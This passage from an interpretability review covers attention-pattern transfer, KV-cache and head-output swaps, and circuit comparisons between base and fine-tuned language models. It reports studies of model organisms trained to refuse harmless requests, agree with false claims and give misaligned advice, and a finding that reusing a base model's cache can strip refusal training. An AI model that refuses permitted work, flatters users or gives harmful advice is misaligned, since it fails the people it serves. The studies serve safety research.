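The failing teachers had components that the standard student lacked, such as learned scaling of each layer's output. When Qin and colleagues added those components to the student with random initial values, attention transfer helped in all four families. The components didn't improve training from scratch. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally have the same architecture, so this mismatch shouldn't affect swaps between them, but it could affect swaps between separately designed models.

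### Fixed patterns in language models

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, ran a similar experiment on a 44-million-parameter language model that had to learn facts about invented people, such as their birthplaces and employers. Normally, the model first learned which answers were common, then stopped improving for a while before it began to learn facts about individuals.

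The team saved checkpoints from one model and used their attention patterns throughout the training of a new one. The new model learned individual facts without a plateau when it used patterns from after the first model's plateau. Learning was slower with patterns from very early in training than with patterns from an untrained model, probably because the early patterns directed attention to the type of fact instead of the person's name.

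By contrast, when the finished model was fine-tuned on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the original people within a few hundred steps, while its attention stayed stable. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the MLPs, and reproduced it in a small network without attention. They tracked average attention to names and other text, not the distance between whole patterns. Even so, swapping patterns between the models before and after fine-tuning would probably give an $M$ near 0.

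Some heads hardly need attention patterns that depend on the text. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, looked for heads whose patterns varied little between texts. Halfway through training, they fixed the pattern of each such head at its average and continued to train the value and output weights. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was only slightly higher than with normal training.

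| Model | 25% of heads fixed | 50% of heads fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | +0.77% | +2.49% |
| 1 billion parameters | +0.51% | +2.03% |

The drop in performance depended on which heads were fixed and when. With 25% of heads fixed, choosing them at random nearly doubled the drop. In the smaller model, fixing heads only after training raised the drop to 8.2%, because the other weights could no longer adapt. Fixing every head is much more harmful. In the experiments with random weights, a model with random attention patterns that never changed with the text was notably worse at language modelling.

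Li, Tai and colleagues also fine-tuned their smaller models on three tasks with the attention patterns still fixed. Average accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of a normal model's, although one task was uninformative because every model scored close to chance. On sentiment classification, the model with half its heads fixed scored 86.8%, compared with 86.4% for the normal model. Fine-tuning could still change the outputs of the fixed heads, though not their attention patterns.

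## Swapping keys, values and head outputs between models

Researchers have moved attention weights, keys, values, whole KV caches and head outputs between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. Each swap replaces a different part of a head's computation, so similar results can have different explanations.

### What each exchange replaces

As in a pattern swap, the donor supplies the vectors and the receiver uses them.

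| Taken from the donor | Attention pattern in that layer | Values the head averages |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Receiver's | Donor's |
| Keys | Receiver's queries with donor's keys | Receiver's |
| KV cache | Receiver's queries with donor's keys | Donor's, for past tokens |
| Head output | Donor's | Donor's |

Swapping only the keys or only the values, as Gupta and colleagues did with Tulu and OLMo, separates where a head attends from what it passes on. A KV-cache patch changes both at once, and a head-output patch copies their combined result. If either patch changes an answer, the donor's heads may have attended to different tokens or written different information from the same tokens.

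Even a value swap leaves attention unchanged only in the layer where it takes place, because it alters what later heads read.

The effect of a key also depends on the query it is paired with. Suppose the base model has a query of 1 and keys of 2 and 0 for two tokens, while the fine-tuned model has a query of −1 and keys of −2 and 0. The scores are 2 and 0 in both models, so both put 0.88 of their attention on the first token. But pairing the base model's query with the fine-tuned model's keys gives scores of −2 and 0, which puts 0.88 on the second token. Fine-tuning is unlikely to flip signs like this, but smaller mismatches could still make a transfer fail, so a failed transfer doesn't prove that the donor's cache lacks the relevant information.

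### One model reads and the other writes

Fine-tuning could make a model answer in German by changing how it reads the prompt, so that the stored keys and values already contain a signal for German. Or it could change how the model produces each word of the answer. Loos and Eberle tested this by giving one model's KV cache to the other, in both directions. Their base models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and they used LoRA to train 12 behaviours into each:

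- four response conventions: answering in German, writing only in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer
- four dispositions: agreeing with false claims, and broad misalignment after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice
- four capabilities: turning shipping records into JSON, a structured data format, in a particular house style; converting English sentences into trees of intents and details; and writing out the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words

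They compared three settings. In the first, the donor supplies the keys and values for every prompt token except the last. In the second, it supplies them for the whole prompt. In the third, the donor also processes each new answer token and supplies its keys and values, but the receiver still generates the answer. For each combination, they sampled 20 answers to each of 43 to 150 prompts.

The fine-tuned model's cache generally made the base model follow the trained conventions, although lowercase writing on Qwen2.5 levelled off at about 48%. Dispositions also transferred substantially, but mostly at the second or third level. For example, Qwen2.5's base model gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time with the whole cache patched in from the model trained on bad medical advice, compared with 7.2% for the fine-tuned model itself and 0.0% for the unpatched base model. Capabilities mostly did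 not transfer, apart from some success with pronunciation.

In the other direction, the fine-tuned models mostly lost their conventions and dispositions when they used the base model's cache, but kept most of their capabilities. Loos and Eberle sort the results by whether the fine-tuned cache is enough to produce a behaviour in the base model and whether the fine-tuned model needs that cache:

| | Fine-tuned model needs its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't need its cache |
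|---|---|---|
| **Cache is enough for the base model** | German, lowercase, refusal, misalignment, agreeing with false claims, step-by-step reasoning on Qwen | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| **Cache is not enough** | Misalignment on Qwen at the first level of coverage | JSON, sentence trees, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

The categories are less clear-cut than the table makes them look. Lowercase writing on Qwen2.5 moved only part of the way in either direction. Performance on JSON and sentence trees did drop at the third level, when the base model also supplied the keys and values of the answer so far. For sentence trees, 17% to 41% of the answers degenerated into repetition, so some of that loss may come from disrupting the model rather than removing a specific skill.

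The difference between conventions and capabilities makes sense if the cache activates things the base model can already do. An explicit instruction can produce all four conventions about as well as fine-tuning does. But the key names and codes of the JSON house style appear only in the training data, so a base model that received a signal to use them still couldn't produce them. Even Georgian pronunciation, which a simple table of letters and sounds fully determines, transferred only partially.

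This is a limit on what ordinary fine-tuning puts in the cache, not on what a cache can hold. Loos and Eberle cite other work that matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks by optimising keys and values directly.

The transfers from fine-tuned to base models support part of the router view. For the patched prompt tokens to affect the answer, the base model's own heads must have moved the new information. However, the cache contains both keys and values, so these experiments can't distinguish whether the base model attended more to certain prompt tokens or read something different from them. The results were similar in Qwen3.5, where most layers use linear attention, so this kind of transfer doesn't require softmax attention in every layer.

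### The tokens that matter most

To find where in the prompt the effect arises, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time. They measured how close the receiver's predictions were to those of each unpatched model. If the patch covers the first $k$ tokens, let $D_B(k)$ be the average KL divergence of the receiver's predictions from the base model's, and $D_F(k)$ the same for the fine-tuned model's. The score is

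$$s(k) = \frac{D_B(k)}{D_B(k) + D_F(k)}$$

The score is 0 when the predictions match the base model and 1 when they match the fine-tuned model. A score of 0.5 could mean either that the predictions are close to both models or that they are equally far from both. The score measures predictions on a fixed answer, not how often the model would show the behaviour when writing freely.

On Qwen2.5, several behaviours moved sharply towards the fine-tuned model within the system prompt, especially at chat-template tokens and the tokens of the name "Qwen". The user's question mostly made little difference. The template tokens just before the answer caused another jump, which was large for dispositions. This explains why the first two levels of coverage gave such different results for dispositions, even though they differ by a single token.

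Qwen3.5 had no system prompt. For conventions and dispositions, the score was still only 0.02 to 0.17 when the fine-tuned model's cache covered everything up to the end of the user's text. Nearly all of the change came from the few template tokens after that text.

Template tokens are the same in every training example, which makes them a convenient place for fine-tuning to store a signal that can influence every answer. Loos and Eberle compare this to a learned steering vector written into the prompt. Averaging over the whole attention map could easily hide the signal, since it would involve only a few positions. Some researchers remove template tokens from comparisons to deal with attention sinks, but this could also remove the most important part.

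### Stronger training changes the result

The main experiments used a LoRA learning rate of $10^{-5}$. At higher rates, fine-tuned models depended less on their own caches. The table shows how often fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 answered in German when they used the base model's cache for every prompt token except the last.

| Learning rate | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | about 0% | about 0% |
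| $10^{-5}$ | about 0% | 60–62% |
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | not given | 92% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 64% | not given |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 86% | not given |

Multiplying the learning rates for full fine-tuning by 7.7 makes its curve nearly match the LoRA curve, so the strength of training seems to matter more than the method. In most of these runs, the fine-tuned cache was still enough to make the base model answer in German. Stronger training therefore produced the same behaviour in two ways, through the cache and through the weights that write the answer. But at the highest rate for full fine-tuning, $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the cache produced German in only 21% of the base model's answers, even though the fine-tuned model almost always used German.

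Full fine-tuning at $10^{-5}$ gave similar results for other behaviours on Qwen2.5 and Llama. When given the base model's prompt cache, the fully fine-tuned models kept their conventions in 62% to 100% of answers, compared with 0% to 47% for LoRA. The claim that fine-tuned conventions depend on the cache therefore applies to fairly light LoRA training. Loos and Eberle tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

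The contrast with capabilities held up better. Even LoRA training at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ did not produce a cache that let the base model do the JSON or sentence-tree tasks.

### Repairing a model with 17 head outputs

An exploratory experiment from 2026 used head outputs to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been fine-tuned with a LoRA to give bad medical advice. The researcher ran the fine-tuned model and its instruction-tuned base on the same prompt, then replaced selected activations in the fine-tuned model with those from the base.

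The search covered 1,008 units, made up of the model's 784 attention heads and 224 slices of its MLPs:

1. Rank the units by how much the LoRA changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Patch each of these separately and measure how far the bad model moves towards the safe answer on multiple-choice medical questions.
3. Keep the units with unusually large effects, and check that they do not damage performance on school science questions.
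4. Add the remaining units one by one, keeping those that improve the whole set without lowering the science score too much.

The final set contained 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices. A language model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions, with the method behind each answer hidden.

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
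| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model with 17 patched heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Bad model with a safety instruction | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The patch nearly matched the clean model, while accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%. Patching the 17 heads moved the score on the multiple-choice medical questions by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for 17 random units. But it also raised the model's preference for correct answers on the science questions by 4.3 logits, so its effect wasn't limited to medical questions. The judge did not rate written answers from a model with random heads patched, so the most impressive result, on written answers, has no direct control.

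The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, but only after the researcher loosened the limit on changes to the science score. Patching 14 units then raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model. Each result comes from one fine-tuned model and one random seed.

The clean model computed the outputs of those 17 heads from its own residual streams, so the patch also carried over the effects of all its earlier layers. The result therefore doesn't show that the bad advice was stored in the heads, which may only be where the clean model's information enters the bad one.

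The experiment would be especially relevant to the router view if the LoRA had changed only MLP weights. The heads' weights would then be identical in both models, so any difference in their outputs would have to come from different inputs. The researcher does describe the LoRA as a rank-1 addition to the last matrix of an MLP, but this is hard to reconcile with the first step of the search. If the LoRA had changed the MLPs in every layer and none of the heads, the 224 MLP slices would have filled all 200 places. If it had changed the MLP in just one layer, only eight slices would have changed, and the other 192 places would have gone to units tied at zero change.

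Other details don't confirm that the heads' weights were unchanged, so someone would need to check the adapter file. Hugging Face's *Model Organisms for EM*, a public collection of such fine-tuned models, includes both rank-1 and rank-32 adapters for the larger Qwen2.5-14B. The recipe that Loos and Eberle took from the same line of work uses rank 32 and trains all linear modules, including those in attention heads. Even if the heads' weights were unchanged, different inputs could have altered both their attention patterns and the content they carried, and patching whole outputs wouldn't show which change mattered.

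The researcher also claims that the method can cure a bad model but can't corrupt a clean one. For the second half of this claim, the researcher averaged the difference between the two models' internal states and added that single direction to the clean model, rather than patching in the bad model's 17 heads. This lowered the multiple-choice safety score from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while a random direction of the same size lowered it only to 19.9. In written answers to 15 questions, though, the clean model went from 14 safe answers to 9 with the real direction and 12 with the random one. That three-answer gap is too small to be strong evidence for or against the claim.

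Patching 17 heads repaired the bad model much better than removing one direction did, so adding one direction to the clean model is a weak test of whether the heads could corrupt it. Loos and Eberle transferred some misalignment into a base model by patching the KV cache. They trained their own models and used broader questions, but their result casts doubt on any general claim that patching cannot corrupt a clean model.

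### One visible change in a rephrasing task

A smaller experiment involved patching head outputs from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B into the pretrained model. The prompt was a request for new adjectives in "The quick fox jumps over the dog" and ended with "The", the first word of the rewritten sentence. The instruction-tuned model's logit for "swift" was 7.37 higher than its logit for "quick", whereas the pretrained model's logit for "quick" was 1.02 higher than its logit for "swift".

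For each head, the table shows the attention from the final "The" to one earlier token in each model, and the share of the 8.39-logit gap that closed when the researcher patched that head's output.

| Head | Attended token | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L30H31 | "quick" | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| L13H23 | colon | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| L16H29 | colon | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
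| L13H15 | colon | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| L22H30 | colon | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| L13H22 | colon | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

L30H31 seems to be a copy-suppression head, like the one McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. A large change in a head's attention pattern does not always come with a large effect. L30H31's pattern changed a lot and the head had the largest effect, but L22H30's pattern changed just as much and that head closed only 4% of the gap.

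We can't tell from the patch whether L30H31 matters more because of its attention or its content, but we can make a rough estimate. Its direct contribution to the preference for "swift" rose from 2.13 logits to 5.7. If the whole contribution came from "quick" and only the attention changed, the contribution would rise in proportion to the attention weight, to $2.13 \times 0.85 / 0.37 = 4.9$ logits. This rise would account for about 77% of the actual increase. The calculation ignores any difference in how the two models convert the residual stream into logits.

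The researcher also patched values alone. In layer 13, this closed about 10% of the gap for heads 20 to 23, more than patching the output of any one of them. These four heads share one set of values in Llama, so a value patch can change all four outputs at once, and the effects of the output patches for heads 22 and 23 already add up to 10%. This is a simpler explanation than the researcher's, which was that the pretrained model's attention patterns may suit the task better. All of these results come from a single prompt, without the chat template that the instruction-tuned model normally receives.

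### Sharing caches between deployed models

Companies often run several fine-tuned versions of the same model on the same long document or conversation. If the versions could share a KV cache, only one would have to process the text. For a 40,000-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, this would cut the wait before the first answer token from 4 seconds to 0.08. Sharing the cache would also be a practical test of how interchangeable the models' internal representations are.

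In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight pairs of models that shared a foundation model. They chose tasks on which the receiver was better than the donor, then made the receiver answer using the donor's cache for the whole prompt. The receiver still did better than the donor alone, but it lost a lot of accuracy. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, most pairs lost more than half their score.

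When Liu and colleagues reused the cache of just one layer and recomputed the rest, the score fell by more than 10% for only 11% of layers on average. These sensitive layers differed between pairs of models but were largely consistent across texts. DroidSpeak therefore recomputes a few layers, chosen in advance for each pair, and reuses the cache for the rest. Liu and colleagues report that this made the wait for the first token up to 3.1 times shorter, with a negligible loss of quality.

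These large losses from full reuse seem to conflict with the KV-cache patches, in which capabilities mostly survived on the base model's prompt cache, but both results can be correct because the tasks and models differ. HotpotQA depends heavily on information spread through a long prompt, while a shipping record or a single word is much less text to process. The DroidSpeak pairs may also have differed more than a base model and its lightly trained LoRA version, which would make a mismatch between queries and keys more likely. The score also measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a model that no longer answered briefly would score worse even if it had found the right fact.

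Average accuracy can also hide changes to individual answers, since two models could have the same score while getting different questions right. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) tested direct cache transfer in five pairs of related checkpoints and found both improvements and losses.

Another option is to make the caches identical from the start. *ICaRus* describes a method that treats a transformer as one part that produces the KV cache and another that predicts words from it. Fine-tuning changes only the second part, so every version can use the same cache, and accuracy is comparable to that of ordinary task-specific fine-tuning. A model can thus learn new tasks without changing its stored keys and values, although its queries may still change and shift where it attends.

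Accuracy tests may also miss a loss of safety training. In *To Cache or Not to Cache* (October 2026), Lin and colleagues reused a base model's cache in its instruction-tuned version. According to Loos and Eberle, most of the models tested became more harmful, and the reused values mattered more than the reused keys. If that result holds, the harm came mainly from the content that heads read from the prompt, not from where they attended. The result also fits the finding that a model's dispositions tend to carry over with its cache. Using a base model's cache could remove bad behaviour added by a narrow fine-tune, but it could also remove a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

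## Whether fine-tuned models use the same heads and connections

Patching a cache or a head's output from one model into another shows that the receiving model can use what the donor computed, but not whether both models do a task with the same heads and the same connections between them. To find out, researchers look for each model's *circuit* for the task, the set of components and connections that carries it out, and compare the two circuits.

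### Nodes, edges and how to find them

The nodes of a circuit are attention heads and MLPs, plus the model's input and output. The edges come from the residual stream. A component $v$ reads the sum of the outputs $o_u$ that every earlier component $u$ has added to the stream, and each term in that sum is an edge from $u$ to $v$. Most edges have little effect on any one task, so the search is for the few that matter. It usually has four steps:

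1. Write prompts for the task, and a corrupted version of each that calls for a different answer.
2. Patch one component's output from the corrupted prompt into a run on the original, and measure how much this hurts the correct answer. To test an edge, replace $o_u$ only in the input of $v$, so that every other component still reads the original.
3. Keep the nodes or edges with the largest effects.
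4. *Ablate* the rest, for example by replacing each remaining output with its average over many prompts, and check whether the model can still do the task.

The last step gives the circuit's *faithfulness*, $F(C)/F(M)$, where $F(C)$ is the accuracy of the circuit alone and $F(M)$ is the accuracy of the full model.

Two models can use the same nodes but connect them with different edges. Suppose a base model uses three heads in a chain, A→B→C→output. After fine-tuning, C reads from A instead of B, and B writes straight to the output. The edges are now A→B, A→C, B→output and C→output. Both circuits contain all three heads, but they share only two of the five distinct edges. Fine-tuning can cause this by changing which directions of the residual stream a head reads from or writes to.

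### The same heads after training on arithmetic

The best-known comparison is by Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They gave models a list of seven boxes and their contents, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and had them complete a sentence like "Box F contains the". They compared the base model, Llama-7B, with Vicuna-7B and two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B (with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (without). Both arithmetic models were much better at the task than Llama-7B, even though their fine-tuning data contained no boxes.

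In Llama-7B, they started with the heads that most directly affect the answer, then worked backwards to the heads that feed those. They counted a head at a particular token position as one node and left all MLPs intact. The final circuit has 72 nodes in four groups:

1. Five *structure readers* collect information at the earlier mention of the box in question.
2. At the box's label in the question, 20 *position detectors* work out where in the list its object is.
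3. Seven *position transmitters* bring that position to the last token.
4. Also at the last token, 40 *value fetchers* use the position to attend to the object, and write its name.

To test whether the middle groups carry a position, Prakash and colleagues patched in their outputs from a prompt with different boxes and objects. If the answer to that prompt was third in its list, the model should name the third object in the original prompt's list. These heads responded mainly to this test rather than to similar tests for the object's name or the box's label. But in eleven variations of the test on the position transmitters, the model named the predicted object at most 38% of the time.

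They then ran Llama-7B's circuit, unchanged, inside the fine-tuned models.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less, so the old circuit still works in the new models. But a faithfulness of 0.88 overstates how complete it is, because most of that accuracy was there before fine-tuning. The old circuit accounts for only six or seven of the 16 points that arithmetic training added.

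A new search in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B found circuits of 175 nodes each. Both contain 54 of Llama's 72 nodes in the same groups, and the added heads have the same functions as the old ones. Running Goat's circuit inside Llama-7B, with all other heads ablated, raised accuracy from 66% to 77% without any training. Llama-7B could therefore already do most of what Goat-7B does on this task, but its other heads lowered its accuracy. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of these heads make the correct answer less likely.

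To locate the improvement, they patched the outputs of one group of heads at a time from each fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, and patching the position transmitters also produced a large gain. The improvement therefore reaches the answer through the value fetchers. But these heads come last in the chain, so patching them also carries over the effects of earlier steps, as in the medical-advice repair.

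The study compares edges only roughly. The groups connect in the same order and through the same kinds of composition in every model, but this could hide changes in the connections between individual heads. For example, five of the value fetchers in Llama-7B appear among the position transmitters in Goat-7B. In FLoat-7B, which was trained on the same data, four of the five are still value fetchers, so the change may be noise in the search.

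### Tasks the base model does badly

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) objected in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier studies chose tasks the base model could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, another raw pretrained model, directly on mathematical tasks that it mostly got wrong.

| Task | Pretrained | After LoRA (rank 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences up to 300 | 18.3% | 80.5% |
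| Multiplication and division | 39.8% | 96.3% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 15.7% | 92.7% |
| Least common multiple | 18.8% | 92.8% |
| Evaluating a linear function | 32.0% | 98.6% |

Testing every edge separately would take too long, so they used a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = \left| \left(o_u^{\text{corrupted}} - o_u^{\text{clean}}\right)^{\top} \frac{1}{5} \sum_{k=1}^{5} \nabla_k L \right|$$

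$L$ measures how far the model's prediction has moved, and $\nabla_k L$ is its gradient at one of five steps between the clean and corrupted activations. The team kept the top 5% of edges at each checkpoint. They counted the nodes that entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, divided by the number of nodes in the initial circuit, and averaged over training. They did the same for edges. Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the added and deleted edges were in the middle layers.

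Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning and two other parameter-efficient methods, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reconnecting existing components.

Some of this difference comes from how they count. A node normally stays in the circuit as long as it keeps some of its edges. If the search treats a head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs, Pythia-1.4B has about 230,000 possible edges, so the top 5% is more than 11,000 edges among about 400 nodes. Most nodes could therefore lose many edges and stay in the circuit. The cut-off also exaggerates small changes in score, as it can in information-flow graphs.

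Wang and colleagues checked that the circuits weren't arbitrary by altering between 10% and 90% of the examples, repeating the search, and comparing the edges. The circuits of the pretrained and fine-tuned models were much more stable than those of a randomly initialised model. Wang and colleagues did not make the same comparison between fine-tuning runs with different random seeds.

There is also some evidence that the changed edges are useful. When Wang and colleagues gave a larger LoRA rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on sequences was 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose five layers at random. On multiplication and division the difference was only half a percentage point. The most-changed layers also used a different learning rate from the rest, which could explain part of the gain unless the random layers did too. The layers that change most are not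 always the most important, as the comparison of attention changes with causal importance showed.

### Why the two studies differ

The choice of task could explain much of the difference. Before fine-tuning, Llama-7B already named the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the boxes, so arithmetic training only had to make the steps of a working method more reliable. Pythia-1.4B got more than 80% of sums up to 300 wrong. A circuit can be faithful to a model that gives wrong answers, so Pythia's circuit before fine-tuning largely explains how it gets these sums wrong. The same connections would be unlikely to produce the right answers after fine-tuning.

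The training data also differed. Pythia was trained on the box task used in the tests, but Goat and FLoat were not. Training directly on a task makes a model more likely to form connections specific to it.

The two groups also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues tested whether a fixed set of heads still works after fine-tuning, while Wang and colleagues compared which edges rank in the top 5%. The same heads could still work in a model even if many of its top edges changed. Applying the edge search to the box task would show how much of the disagreement is due to the method. Wang's tasks could test the explanation based on difficulty, because Pythia's accuracy before fine-tuning was 46.9% on sums up to 100 but only 9.9% on sums up to 500. If that explanation is right, more edges should change for the larger numbers.

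### Keeping the same top eight heads

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, compared several kinds of training from one starting model. They studied conflicts between a prompt and a model's memory, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". Their "base" model is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, so "pre-existing" means present before their own training, not necessarily present after pretraining. (In the cue experiments, the relevant heads were already present in a raw pretrained model.)

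The starting model followed the prompt in 55.8% of the cases where it gave one of the two answers. SFT on examples of such conflicts raised this to 62.0%, and DPO to 64.6%. Five variants of GRPO, a common form of RL, added between 0.4 and 3.6 points.

Gupta and Gupta knocked out each of the 336 heads in turn, in the starting model and six of the trained ones, and listed the eight with the largest effects in each model. Every trained model's top eight included seven or eight of the starting model's, whereas two random sets of eight would share 0.2 heads on average. In the 3B models they tested, all eight were the same. When they ran the same search on a task that required only recall from memory, none of these heads were in the top eight.

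The overlap does not prove that the mechanism is unchanged, because a head can stay in the top eight while attending to different tokens, writing different information or receiving input from different heads. The overlap also doesn't track improvement. Both GRPO models in the comparison kept all eight heads and barely improved, while the DPO model kept seven and improved most. Gupta and Gupta note that even unrelated tasks can have similar sets of heads. The recall control addresses that concern, but not the others.

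They therefore added two kinds of intervention. They first removed each set of heads on both tasks. Without the conflict heads, the logit difference between the two answers fell by 6.76 on the conflict task, and the other answer became more likely in 84% of cases. On the recall task, the difference fell by only 0.35, and the other answer became more likely in only 0.8% of cases. Removing the recall heads had a large effect on recall (6.79) but also a moderate one on conflicts (1.90), so the separation isn't complete.

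The second intervention doesn't depend on which heads are involved. It uses a direction calculated from the starting model's residual stream at the last token, by taking the average over cases where the model followed the prompt and subtracting the average over cases where it followed its memory. This direction was added or subtracted in different models while each answered a separate set of questions. The table shows how often the model gave only the prompt's answer.

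| Intervention | Random direction | Direction from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Add to the starting model | 46.0% | 56.9% |
| Subtract from the DPO model | 70.1% | 42.5% |
| Subtract from the conflict-SFT model | 67.2% | 26.7% |

Adding the direction at the highest strength that passed all the side-effect checks recovered 35% of DPO's gain. This is good evidence that the starting model could already represent the choice between prompt and memory, and that the representation affects its answers.

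The subtractions are harder to interpret. The untouched starting model scored 46.7%, so subtracting the direction from the conflict-SFT model did much more than undo its training. The subtraction was also two and a half times as strong as the addition, and more answers did not clearly match either option. The trained models evidently still depend on this direction, but they could do so even if training had not changed anything about it. The direction left 65% of DPO's gain unrecovered, so DPO may have made other changes.

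### RL and the empty reasoning block

Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. To turn reasoning off, the chat template inserts an empty four-token reasoning block before the answer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained three of these models with GRPO on mathematics while reasoning was off (*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2026). The 8B model's accuracy on 90 competition problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model with reasoning on. The answers also became longer and contained more phrases such as "wait".

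The team suspected that RL was reactivating the reasoning mode instead of teaching new skills. To measure this, they ran the original model on the same text in both modes and took the average difference $v$ between its activations in a middle layer. If $\delta$ is the change in activations caused by RL, the shift towards the reasoning mode is

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

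A value of 1 would mean RL had moved the model as far along $v$ as switching the mode does. The 8B model reached 0.56.

Information about the empty block can reach later tokens only through attention, and about 90% of heads give the block less than 1% of their attention weight. In the original 8B model, Zhu and colleagues blocked attention to the empty block in the 5% of heads that attend to it most, and $\alpha$ rose to 0.78. Doing the same in an equal number of random heads gave an $\alpha$ of 0.03.

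They then patched the output of one head at a time from the RL-trained model into the original. The table shows the head with the largest effect in each model (layers and heads are numbered from one) and how much of the full RL shift it produced.

| Model | Head | Share of RL shift | Attention to empty block in original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L18H19 | 44% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | L18H19 | 37% | 27.5% |
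| Qwen3-1.7B | L19H13 | 54% | 18.7% |

The three heads with the largest effects in each model are all among the 5% that attend most to the block. So RL seems to act through heads that were already attending to the signal for "no reasoning". As with other head-output patches, the change could be in where these heads attend or in what they output. These tests measured activations on fixed text, so they don't show that any one head improves accuracy.

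A separate experiment did measure accuracy, swapping only an eight-dimensional part of the residual stream that distinguishes the two modes, at almost every layer of the 8B model. Giving the RL-trained model the original's values lowered its accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%, removing 75% of its gain. The reverse swap raised the original's accuracy from 18.9% to 30.0%, half of the gain. Swapping eight dimensions chosen for their overall variance removed 22% of the gain and transferred 25%. Each figure comes from 180 answers, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference in the first direction is large.

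### Newly active heads

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) seems at first to show the opposite, reporting that training for reasoning makes new, specialised attention heads emerge. The baseline was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Park and colleagues found circuits with the same gradient method as Wang and colleagues, using problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The baseline's circuit has 56 heads. A head counts as "emergent" if it is in a trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

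| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | 32 |
| SFT on reasoning examples | 34 |
| GRPO on competition-style problems | 19 |
| GRPO on school word problems | 20 |

About two thirds of the baseline's heads remained in the distilled model's circuit. New heads mostly stayed once they appeared during SFT, but during GRPO they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell.

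The heads that are new to the circuit already existed in the model. Part of the difference may also come from the prompts. Park and colleagues gave the baseline text in its usual style, such as "To determine the…", and gave the reasoning models openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some heads may be responding to the style of the text, and might have appeared in the baseline's circuit if it had been given the same prompts.

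To test whether the new heads matter, the team removed 5 to 10 at a time. In the distilled 1.5B model, accuracy fell from 30.0% to 26.6% on AIME 2024, a difference of one problem out of 30, and from 26.6% to 16.6% on AIME 2025. But on two other tests, removing heads found only in the baseline's circuit did more damage than removing the new ones. Scores on science questions fell from 18.6% to 12.1%, compared with 17.1% when the new heads were removed, and scores on easier competition problems fell from 66.2% to 53.0%, compared with 59.0%. Heads that had supposedly left the circuit therefore still mattered. In the distilled 7B model, removing the new heads raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 53.3%.

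After SFT, removing about ten of the new heads brought every score close to zero. This doesn't show that those heads are specific to reasoning, because the 1.5B models are so fragile. Removing heads associated with trivia questions also reduced the distilled model's scores to zero.

The two studies don't directly conflict. A head that already reads the empty block could join the circuit for competition problems once RL changes its output, and would then count as both pre-existing and emergent. Their conclusions about RL are close, since Park and colleagues also think that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing pathways. The larger numbers of new heads that Park and colleagues report come from distillation and SFT, which Zhu and colleagues did not test.

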